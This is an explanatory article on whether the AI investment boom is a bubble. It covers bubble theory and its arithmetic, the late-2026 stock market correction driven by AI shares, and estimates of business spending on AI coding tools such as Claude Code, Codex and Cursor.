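# Is the AI boom a bubble? Coding tools, data centres and the market correction of 2026

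## What counts as a bubble, and what counts as a correction?

The AI boom is the surge in investment, sales and share prices that followed the spread of generative artificial intelligence from late 2022. Customers pay to use AI models, and many buy AI coding tools, in which a model writes, changes and tests programs. Technology companies spend far more on the data centres where the models run. The five largest builders (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) expected capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, of about $700 billion in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on the risks of over-investment.

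AI shares carried the US stock market to record highs in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that by 20 November the S&P 500 and Dow indexes had fallen more than 10% below those records. Investors and economists disagree about whether the AI boom is a lasting change in the economy or a bubble, partly because they use the words loosely.

### Who pays whom

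The money starts with companies that buy coding tools for their programmers. They pay by subscription or by the token, the small piece of text in which models read and write. Some tools come directly from AI labs, the companies that train leading models. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code, which can work alongside a programmer or take over a whole task. Other tools come from software firms that pay a lab for its model and build a product around it. The labs also sell through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the research firm Sacra. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

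A lab spends much of this revenue, and much of its investors' money, on computing. Anthropic has signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw). It also uses chips owned by SpaceX. Most of the suppliers are hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as the five builders above. Others are neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Hyperscalers and neoclouds pay construction firms, power suppliers and chip makers, above all Nvidia, which took in $75.2 billion from data-centre products in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). Banks and bondholders lend to companies at several points in this chain.

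All of these payments depend on the user's budget. The newsletter writer cuecloud points out in *Prologue* that "AI spending" is not a source of money, so the customer has to take each dollar from wages, extra revenue, higher prices or lower costs.

Suppliers also fund their customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own stakes in Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) listed in June, and all sell it computing or chips. In September 2025 Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI committed to buying millions of Nvidia chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia" (quoted in Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle*, 2026). Analysts call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The sales are real, but they are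 weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer that pays from its own earnings.

### Corrections and bear markets

A correction is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its latest high. No authority sets the threshold; Fidelity's *What is a market correction?* calls it a general convention. Charles Schwab's *Market Correction* says the name comes from the idea that such a drop "corrects" prices back to their long-term trend. The 10% rule doesn't test that idea, since an index can fall that far because it was too high or because investors panicked without good reason.

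Corrections are common. Fidelity calculates that the S&P 500 has spent more than a third of the time since 1927 at least 10% below a recent high. The usual worry is that the fall will reach 20%, which Wall Street calls a bear market. Morningstar's *What's the Difference Between a Bear Market and a Correction?* explains that once an index crosses that line, analysts count the entire decline from the peak as part of the bear market. Investors therefore cannot yet know during a 10% fall whether it will end as a correction or become part of a bear market. A deeper fall is also harder to recover from. An index that drops from 100 to 90 needs to rise 11% to return to 100, and one that drops to 80 needs to rise 25%.

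### Price, value and the hope of resale

Anyone can identify a correction from a price chart, but a bubble is harder to identify because it depends on the gap between an asset's price and its value, which nobody observes directly. Specialists have no agreed definition of a bubble, according to *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), and they apply the word to single assets, industries and whole economies. In everyday use, it often means only that prices have risen fast. More narrowly, it means a price well above what the asset's expected future cash payments justify, held up by the hope of reselling at a higher price.

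Economists write this as a sum:

P = F + B

P is the market price. F is the fundamental value, the worth today of all the cash the asset should pay its owner in future. B is the bubble, which Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, describe as the part of the price that rests on expected resale. Future cash counts for less than cash in hand, so F discounts each payment by the yearly return, r, that investors require for waiting and for bearing risk:

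F = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is next year's expected payment, D₂ the payment after that, and so on.

If a share will pay $5 a year for ever and investors require a 10% return, its fundamental value, F, is 5/0.10, or $50. If the share sells for $80, the bubble component, B, is $30. Someone who buys at $80 needs $8 in the first year to earn 10%. The dividend provides only $5, so the price must rise by $3, to $83. F is still $50, so B has grown from $30 to $33, or by 10%. The next buyer also needs a 10% return, so B must grow by 10% again the following year.

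| Year | F | B | P | Bubble's part of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $30.00 | $80.00 | 38% |
| 1 | $50 | $33.00 | $83.00 | 40% |
| 5 | $50 | $48.32 | $98.32 | 49% |
| 10 | $50 | $77.81 | $127.81 | 61% |

A bubble collapses if the price merely stops rising. A share that stays at $80 and pays $5 a year returns 6.25%, so holders who want 10% sell until the price falls to $50, where the $5 alone returns 10%. The bubble component of the price, B, must therefore grow at the required rate of return for as long as the bubble lasts.

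The bubble must grow faster still if buyers know that it may burst. Suppose they see a one-in-five chance each year that the price will drop to $50. To earn 10% on average, they need B to reach $41.25 in the years when it survives, a rise of 37.5%. The bubble can therefore speed up while everyone in it expects it to end. Buying is still reasonable, since each buyer earns the required return on average, so *Rational Bubbles* (2024) treats such a bubble as compatible with fully rational investors, without denying that irrational ones exist. In other theories, emotion plays the main role. Overconfident buyers set the price, and pessimists find it too costly or too risky to bet against them.

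Engsted (2014) notes in *Fama on bubbles* that the theory also rules out a bubble in any asset whose price has an upper limit, because B would eventually reach the limit and buyers would see that coming. Data centres have something close to such a limit, since nobody should pay much more for one than it costs to build another. Bubbles in the strict sense are therefore mainly a matter of company shares, though data centres can still be overbuilt.

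### Overpriced shares, overbuilt data centres, unsafe borrowing

Overbuilding means investing in so much capacity that customers won't pay enough for it to give investors the return they need. Suppose an owner spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips will earn rent for five years. To recover the money with a 10% return, the owner needs about $2.6 billion a year after running costs. If rival capacity pushes that down to $2 billion, five years of rent, discounted at 10%, are worth only $7.6 billion at the start, and the owner has lost $2.4 billion. The building may be full the whole time, because idle chips would earn even less, so high usage doesn't rule out overbuilding.

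The same case shows why share prices and debts should be judged separately. If investors foresaw the lower rent and valued the project at $7.6 billion, its shares were never overpriced. A lender with the data centre as security would recover a $5 billion loan in full, but not a $9 billion one.

Commentators tend to treat these matters as one. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, told CNN in November 2025 that AI showed four classic signs of a bubble: overvaluation, over-investment, over-leverage and over-ownership. Business Today's *'The most hated bubble in history'* (2025) reported the interview, and Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Sharma's later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, lists the same signs. But finding one of them does not establish the others, because overvaluation concerns share prices, over-investment concerns physical capacity, over-leverage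 concerns debt, and over-ownership, meaning that too many savers hold the same shares, concerns how many people a fall would hurt.

In 2000, the network equipment maker Cisco had a sound business but overpriced shares. The company prospered, yet its shares took about 25 years to get back near their peak, a recovery that Blockworks' *Friday charts* credits to AI. Gradient Flow's *The Bear Case for AI Data Centers* makes the case that data centres are being overbuilt even if AI keeps improving and demand lasts, because spending has run far ahead of proven revenue and the equipment loses value unusually fast.

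Oracle is an example of how debt can be the weak point. At the end of its 2026 financial year it had nearly $130 billion of debt and had signed $260 billion of leases on AI projects yet to begin, largely to serve a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all those data centres were needed, Oracle's lenders would still depend heavily on one customer. In January 2026 Haver Analytics, using figures up to the third quarter of 2025, argued that even a sharp fall in AI shares need not cause a wider crisis, because large firms were paying for much of the investment from their own cash. ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) reported that by November 2026 AI companies were increasingly selling bonds to raise money, which weakens that argument.

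A technology's usefulness also doesn't protect the people who invest in it. Amazon's cloud arm grew 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in 18 quarters. theCUBE Research takes this as proof of real demand but still regards the return on the invested capital as the harder question. If many firms build rival networks, competition drives prices down towards the running cost, so users get a cheap service and the builders may never recover their outlay. Hirano and colleagues mention the Radio Corporation of America, the defining technology stock of the 1920s, whose shares collapsed while radio went on spreading. In their model, the knowledge built up during a bubble stays productive after prices fall. They also quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who says that industrial bubbles can even be good for society. He may be right, but investors who bought near the top still bear the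 losses.

### Why a test for overpricing is also a test of the analyst

The example of the $80 share supplied F. With a real company an analyst has to estimate it, and small changes in the assumptions about growth or required return can remove the bubble without any change in the price. Suppose the price is still $80 and next year's dividend is $5. If the dividend will never grow and investors require 10%, F is $50 and the bubble is $30. If the dividend will grow by 3.75% a year, F is 5/(0.10 − 0.0375), which is $80, and there is no bubble. If the dividend will never grow but investors require only 6.25%, F is again $80.

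The economist Eugene Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. In *My Life in Finance*, he explains that researchers can test whether prices fully reflect available information only together with a model of the returns that investors require. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives an example. A researcher assumes that markets price shares correctly and that a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. If the data contradict this combination, the researcher cannot tell whether the market misprices shares or the model is wrong. An analyst who finds Nvidia overpriced has the same problem, since the growth forecast may be wrong instead.

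In a remark recorded by Econlib, Fama concludes that talk of bubbles is mostly hindsight because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. He also points to the lack of reliable evidence that anyone can predict price falls. Engsted answers that this lack of evidence counts only against bubbles with a foreseeable end. The share with a one-in-five chance of bursting each year contains a large bubble, yet its buyers can expect a normal return and cannot tell when the fall will come. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) offers some evidence between the two positions. It found that a sharp rise in an industry's shares does not predict poor returns on average but does make a crash more likely.

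Wang and Chen accept that no method avoids the problem, and recommend judging each layer of the industry separately, using several kinds of evidence. In May 2026 they saw bubble-like pricing in private AI labs, speculative data-centre projects and application firms with thin profits, but substantial revenue at the largest listed suppliers.

The joint-hypothesis problem applies to falling prices as much as to rising ones. In the version of the $80 share with growing dividends and no bubble, the fundamental value drops to $72 if investors come to require a return about 0.7 percentage points higher, perhaps because interest rates have risen. In an index of such shares, that 10% fall would count as a correction even though there was no bubble.

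## Has the correction already happened?

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, has already had a correction by the usual definition, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. It closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). On 20 November it closed at 6,910.39, which is 11.6% lower. It has since recovered part of the loss. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives the latest close, on 4 December, as 7,297.07, which is 6.7% below the record.

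The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell by 18% between the same dates in October and November. On 4 December it was still 12.4% below its record. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies, had peaked in August, so its correction is measured from then. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) put the Dow about 5% below that peak on the day the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq set their records.

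### Six weeks from record to low

AI shares had driven the market to its record. On 6 October Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion, and Lisa Su, who runs the rival chip designer AMD, said demand for computing still exceeded supply. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS remained confident in AI but warned that the rally had narrowed to fewer companies.

Technology shares began to fall within days. On 14 October, after a report of faster inflation, the S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.9%, while the Dow barely moved, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). By 20 October the Nasdaq was 4.3% below its record and the S&P 500 only 1.4%. Patrick Ryan of Madison Investments, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026), said investors were moving out of AI shares and into parts of the market that had done better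 recently. Two days later the Nasdaq dropped another 2.6%, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called the latest shudder for AI stocks.

A much larger fall came on 5 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections. The Nasdaq lost 5% and the Dow more than 1,800 points. Compton (2026) reported in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* that investors were reconsidering the prospects for AI and for new data centres under the incoming Congress. Even so, the S&P 500 closed on 13 November only 3.3% below its record.

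Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already resigned on 12 November. According to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), he had admitted days earlier to being unfaithful to his wife, and there were allegations that the woman was a Chinese spy. Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower but were down only about 4% by midday. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next six trading days, which Lichtenberg calls its longest losing streak since February 2020.

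The Nasdaq entered its correction on Monday 16 November, when it closed at 24,556.89, 11% below its record. Nvidia then reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time and beat earnings expectations, but its shares fell 23% over the week, according to *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81.34 billion and valued the lab at $1.414 trillion. The shares rose 17% on the first day. The S&P 500 lost 2% that day, and more than 90% of its stocks fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

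The S&P 500 and the Dow followed the Nasdaq into correction on 20 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives closing levels of 6,910.39 for the S&P 500, 48,147.33 for the Dow and 22,617.73 for the Nasdaq. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was examining its accounts. Anthropic fell 8.5% but stayed about 7% above its offer price. The selling also hit Asian markets that depend on chip makers, and Taiwan's index fell 5.65% that day to finish its worst week since October 1997.

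### The rebound and the fall of 4 December

Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and its shares jumped 33%. The S&P 500 rose 4.73% to 7,237.17, the Nasdaq 6.51% to 24,089.56 and the Dow 3.01% to 49,595.31, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026). It was the market's best day since April 2025. The S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion in market value it had lost since its record high.

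*Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) reported that AI shares slipped again on Tuesday while much of the market rose. On Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2%, which took it past the correction threshold, but it recovered to end 0.3% lower. That week Anthropic's shares also briefly traded below their offer price. The indexes rose on Friday, but Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) noted that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008.

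On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and the Nasdaq 2.37%. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat and nearly 20% below an internal target. The news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC. Nvidia's shares fell 7.81%. The S&P 500 ended the week almost unchanged.

| Close | What had just happened | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq | Below record |
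|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct | Record for both indexes | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 20 Oct | Investors moving out of AI shares | 7,712.57 | 1.4% | 26,424.82 | 4.3% |
| 13 Nov | Day after Huang resigned | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| 16 Nov | Nasdaq correction | 7,427.40 | 5.0% | 24,556.89 | 11.0% |
| 19 Nov | Anthropic's first trading day | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | 23,879.20 | 13.5% |
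| 20 Nov | S&P 500 and Dow corrections | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| 23 Nov | Huang's return | 7,237.17 | 7.4% | 24,089.56 | 12.7% |
| 27 Nov | Recovery in AI shares | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| 4 Dec | OpenAI and Nvidia reports | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

About half of the Nasdaq's fall had happened by 13 November, compared with little more than a quarter of the S&P 500's. The rest of the S&P 500's fall came in a single week. Any explanation has to account for both the slow slide in technology shares and the sudden plunge in the wider market.

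### Interest rates

Higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits and make borrowing for data centres more expensive. By 16 November markets put the chance of a quarter-point rate rise in December at 93.7%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026). Two days later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published minutes showing that almost all officials thought a further rise would probably be appropriate.

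Bond yields don't support rising rates as the main cause, though. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was at least 5.28% on the day shares hit their record. It had fallen below 5.12% by 20 October, and it touched 4.91% on 20 November, the worst day for shares. If rising rates had driven the fall in shares, yields should have risen. Shares and yields usually fall together when frightened investors sell shares to buy government bonds.

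The $80 share with growing dividends, from the discussion of bubbles above, would lose 10% of its value if investors required a return about 0.7 percentage points higher. Government yields fell by nearly 0.4 points between the record and the low, so to produce that fall, the extra return that investors demand for risk would have had to rise by about one point. Investors can become that nervous within six weeks, but the cause of the fall would then be whatever made them nervous.

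The fall on 4 December is a cleaner test of whether interest rates explain the losses. A report that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November led traders to expect two rate rises in 2027 instead of three, and bond yields fell. That should have helped technology shares, yet they dropped more than 3.8%. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day. Rates remain a plausible reason for the losses of 14 October, which followed the inflation report, and for some of the trouble at companies that borrow heavily. SpaceX, for example, had to offer 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale.

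### Nvidia's own troubles

Nvidia's shares were falling well before Huang left, as EconoTimes reported at the time in *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026). The company's reported market value was nearly $6 trillion on 6 October. On the morning he resigned, a drop of 12% to 14% took it below $4 trillion, so it must have been worth no more than about $4.6 trillion the evening before, roughly a fifth less than on 6 October.

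If Nvidia's share price on 6 October is set at 100, it was a little under 60 by 20 November, after a fall of more than 40%. The shares lost 23% in the last week, so they began that week at about 78. The 33% jump on Huang's return brought them back to about 79. His return therefore reversed the fall in the week after the resignation but restored almost none of what Nvidia had lost earlier.

Huang's departure is therefore a good explanation for the plunge of mid-November but a poor one for the slide before it. It doesn't fully explain even the plunge, since the reports about Nvidia's accounts came out on 20 November. His return left the regulator's questions unanswered and the trouble over exports unresolved. After his resignation, the US government had issued a new rule restricting China's access to the best AI chips, and on 3 December senators questioned Huang about how Nvidia chips had ended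 up there.

Investors may have been reacting to more than Huang himself. President Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and some buyers may have concluded that the company had a protector in Washington. Others were probably just buying because prices had fallen steeply. Later that week, Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group said the market was so oversold that a bounce was inevitable.

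Companies other than Nvidia also accounted for most of the rebound. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion, so its 33% rise added some $1.2 trillion, or roughly 40% of the S&P 500's gain that day. The remaining $1.8 trillion went to other companies. Some of them depend on Nvidia for investment as well as chips, and Huang's departure had put those deals in doubt. A change of chief executive at one supplier could therefore alter the outlook for many other firms, which would mean the AI industry was more fragile than its revenue suggested.

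### Doubt about the return on AI spending

The news agencies' most common explanation is that investors doubt whether AI will earn enough to justify the money going into chips and data centres. Timing is a weak test of this explanation because the doubt is years old. The Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) called it a longstanding fear, to which investors had recently added worries about high borrowing costs and the prospect of tougher rules under the Democrats.

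The pattern of losses is better evidence. On 20 November the technology sector fell 7.11%, while makers of consumer staples, such as food and household goods, rose 0.68%. On 23 November technology rose 9.03%. An index of chip makers was up 106.6% for the year in mid-June but only about 43% by 16 November, so it lost roughly 31% of its value in between. Much of that loss may have come late in the period, since AMD was still setting records in October.

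The losses spread to other industries at the worst moments. At midday on 20 November, when the Dow was up, the technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that money was leaving technology but not the market. By the close, ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had fallen. But these broad losses lasted only a few days, and the swings before and after them were mainly in technology. The ten largest companies make up about 40% of the S&P 500, and eight of them are technology companies, so a fall in AI shares can pull the index down even when most companies are gaining. The Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributed both the year's big gains and the November slide to AI shares.

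Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the same week that the company reported the largest quarter in its history. Investors were evidently worried about sales in later years, or about whether the accounts could be trusted, rather than about customers having already stopped buying.

The report about OpenAI on 4 December bore more directly on the doubt about returns, because it concerned a lab's income from customers. Nvidia's fall that day is hard to interpret because news of its late filing came at the same time. The effect on SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, is clearer. Its shares had been up 15% in Tokyo but finished 7% down, and the Associated Press attributed the reversal partly to the OpenAI report. A single missed target could move the share price so far because investors had valued OpenAI on the assumption of very fast growth.

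Fear of regulation fits 5 November well but explains less of what followed. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the lab was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors who feared any slowdown in AI would probably have sold.

Most likely, doubts about future returns had been pushing AI shares down since October, and Huang's resignation and the questions about Nvidia's accounts turned the slide into a rout. Expected rate rises made investors less forgiving but did not determine the timing.

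### Has a bubble burst?

The economist Dean Baker wrote in *The AI Bubble* (2026), on the morning of Huang's return, that the bubble was deflating fast, and that this was good news because it had been directing money to the wrong places. He considered the affair the least of Nvidia's problems and gave more weight to sales that he says went to Chinese front companies and to the financing deals Huang had arranged. His list of losses for the year up to 20 November includes Nvidia at 32.7%, Intel at 39%, the neocloud CoreWeave at 44.8% and Oracle at 48.1%.

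The opposite reading is that investors panicked and the businesses are sound. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade called the move "highly sentiment driven" and pointed out that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank said growth and earnings remained strong. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management thought a technology correction was overdue.

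Larkin's figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because one in three is a substantial risk and 15 cases are too few to give a precise estimate. Some of those corrections also had nothing in common with this one. The S&P 500 would enter a bear market if it closed at or below 6,255, which is 14.3% under its level on 4 December. The Nasdaq was within 2.4% of its own bear-market threshold on 20 November.

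The rebound is awkward for both sides. If Nvidia's price on 20 November matched the value of its future profits, Huang's return must have raised that value by a third over a weekend. That is possible, given his part in the company's deals and his standing with the president. It is easier to believe that the price had fallen too far, as Larkin's side would say, or that investors' mood had been moving it in both directions, as Baker's side would expect in a bubble. The jump alone can't show which of the two prices was closer to what the company was worth.

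The size of the fall doesn't settle the question either, because a price can drop by a tenth without any bubble, as the $80 share with growing dividends did. If the whole market was in a bubble, most of that bubble remains. Even after the fall of 4 December, the S&P 500 was about 6.6% higher than at the start of the year. Baker allowed for a partial recovery and wrote that there was "still much more to go", so his claim is hard to refute with a few weeks of prices.

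The evidence that a bubble has burst is strongest for the companies that depend most on borrowed money. On 4 December, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave's dropped another 12%. Neither company's shares made a lasting recovery after Huang's return, so panic is a less convincing explanation for their losses than for Nvidia's. But heavy debt can bring down a company's share price without a bubble, so these falls don't prove that there was one.

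## How much do customers spend on AI coding tools?

Businesses spend about $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives the venture capital firm's estimate from a year earlier as $4 billion. An eightfold rise in real sales would be strong evidence of a lasting shift, but the estimate has weaknesses, as do many of the revenue figures AI companies report.

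### Where the $34 billion comes from

Menlo concluded that businesses spend $176.8 billion a year on putting AI to use, including $77.3 billion on finished applications. Coding is the largest application, ahead of chatbots, which account for $25 billion. Menlo combined its own market analysis with a poll that Morning Consult conducted for it in September 2026 of nearly 400 US executives, who together oversaw more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*.

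Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, account for $24 billion of the $34 billion spent on coding tools, up from about $1 billion the year before. Independent firms such as Cursor and Cognition account for $10.1 billion, 2.9 times as much as before. The independents must have had about $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly four-fifths of the market, but their share has since dropped to 30%. Together the two groups make up the whole total, which leaves nothing for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, so the true total may be higher unless Menlo counted Copilot among the independents.

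The period the money covers is also unclear. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) presents Menlo's overall total as spending during 2026. Yue's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (2026) describes it as the annualised rate businesses had reached by September. The difference is large in a market growing this fast. If monthly spending on coding tools rose steadily from the 2025 average in January to a rate of $34 billion a year in September, then stayed level, businesses would spend only about $23 billion in 2026.

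Menlo also has a financial interest in the result. Its report discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic, and a large market led by Anthropic makes that investment look more valuable. Menlo published the estimate eight days after Anthropic filed to sell shares and 16 days before they began trading. The total is meant to cover the whole world, but everyone surveyed was American. The estimate may still be right, but it needs checking against other evidence.

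### Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Anthropic said on 12 February 2026 that Claude Code's annualised revenue was above $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Businesses accounted for over half of that, according to Verity News. Sacra's summary of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, splits revenue into usage charges and subscriptions, with no separate line for Claude Code.

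Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives later estimates from TickerTrends, a data firm that extrapolated from the February number. Claude Code passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June. It hardly grew in July, from $14.26 billion on the 6th to $14.35 billion on the 27th, before reaching $15.12 billion on 10 August. Huxiu suggests that Anthropic had already won over the programmers who were easiest to convince.

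Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in late May to about $65 billion at the end of July. If TickerTrends is right, nearly all of that $18 billion increase came from outside Claude Code. Some of it probably still came from coding, because Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot all buy access to Claude for their own products. The extrapolation may also have drifted from the real figure after five months without a new one from Anthropic.

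The Codex figure is even less reliable. TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex, which gives $8.83 billion. A 30% share would give $5.9 billion.

The two TickerTrends estimates add up to $23.95 billion, almost exactly Menlo's $24 billion. The match is less reassuring than it looks because Menlo counts only businesses, whereas the Claude Code estimate starts from a figure that included individual subscribers, who supplied nearly half the revenue in February. The totals should agree only if individuals now contribute very little or if errors happen to cancel out.

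Cursor's revenue is known only roughly. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a comparison of usage data posted online, puts it above $3 billion a year, citing only "public data".

GitHub Copilot's position is less clear. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, calls it the coding leader among large companies. Bratton's *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers from late 2025, often in place of Copilot and Cursor. Both could be true if many companies still hold Copilot licences but spend most of their money on other tools.

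| Product | Annualised revenue | Users | Basis of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $15.1 billion (August) | Weekly users doubled between 1 January and 12 February | Extrapolated from Anthropic's February figure |
| Codex | $8.8 billion (August) | Over 5 million a week in June; about 20 million in August, including ChatGPT Work | Assumed share of OpenAI's business revenue |
| Cursor | Over $3 billion | – | Unnamed public data |
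| GitHub Copilot | – | First among large companies, according to a16z | – |

OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT app and began counting its users together with those of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, so the jump from 5 million to 20 million Codex users is not a fourfold rise in programmers.

Spending per user has risen as well. Weave, which tracks more than 200 companies, found that the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled in the first half of 2026 while the number of active users tripled, so those companies' total Claude Code bills must have risen at least sixfold. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Menlo's wider survey, in which spending grew faster than the number of organisations paying. An agent can keep using tokens after the employee who started it stops work, so a company's bill can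 grow without any new staff using the tool.

### How annualised revenue can mislead

Most of these numbers are annualised, and the method matters. Willison (2026) quotes the Reuters columnist Karen Kwok on how Anthropic does it:

Annualised revenue = 13 × (usage sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscriptions)

If customers use $4 billion of tokens in 28 days and pay $0.8 billion in monthly subscriptions, the annualised total is $61.6 billion ($4 billion × 13 plus $0.8 billion × 12), but the company has received $4.8 billion.

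Because Anthropic is growing so fast, its annualised revenue is far higher than its revenue in any actual year. Its annualised revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July, but its revenue for the 12 months to the end of September was about $35 billion. The annualised figures were still a fair guide to the current pace. In late May, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion, which SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated was equivalent to $11.75 billion a quarter. Its revenue for the second quarter turned out to be $11.56 billion.

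Annualising revenue is riskier when sales are uneven. A customer that spends $100 million in four weeks on a single project, such as rewriting an old banking system, adds $1.3 billion to annualised revenue. If the customer stops there, it brings in only $100 million that year. Anthropic is exposed to such swings because usage charges make up 79% of its revenue and its five largest customers supply about a quarter. Herrera and Kahn (2026) point out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many contracts let customers cut their usage with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

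Annualised revenue does have the advantage of showing a slowdown sooner than yearly accounts. The Wall Street Journal report that hurt AI shares on 4 December put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. If it stayed there throughout 2027, OpenAI would still report much higher revenue for 2027 than for 2026, because its annualised revenue was little more than $20 billion at the start of 2026.

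### The labs' growth has slowed

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, combines the revenue of the two largest labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that customers switching between them don't distort the trend. Their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue have ever grown by even 100% a year.

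You and Bye offer two explanations for the growth. Coding agents may have become good enough to be widely useful around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. In that case, the growth would be a single burst, like the one after the launch of ChatGPT, and would fade as the market filled up. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open up new kinds of work, in which case bursts like this one could keep coming.

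Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter fit a fading burst better. Sacra gives the quarterly revenue:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase in dollars | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | – | – |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.82 billion | 144% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

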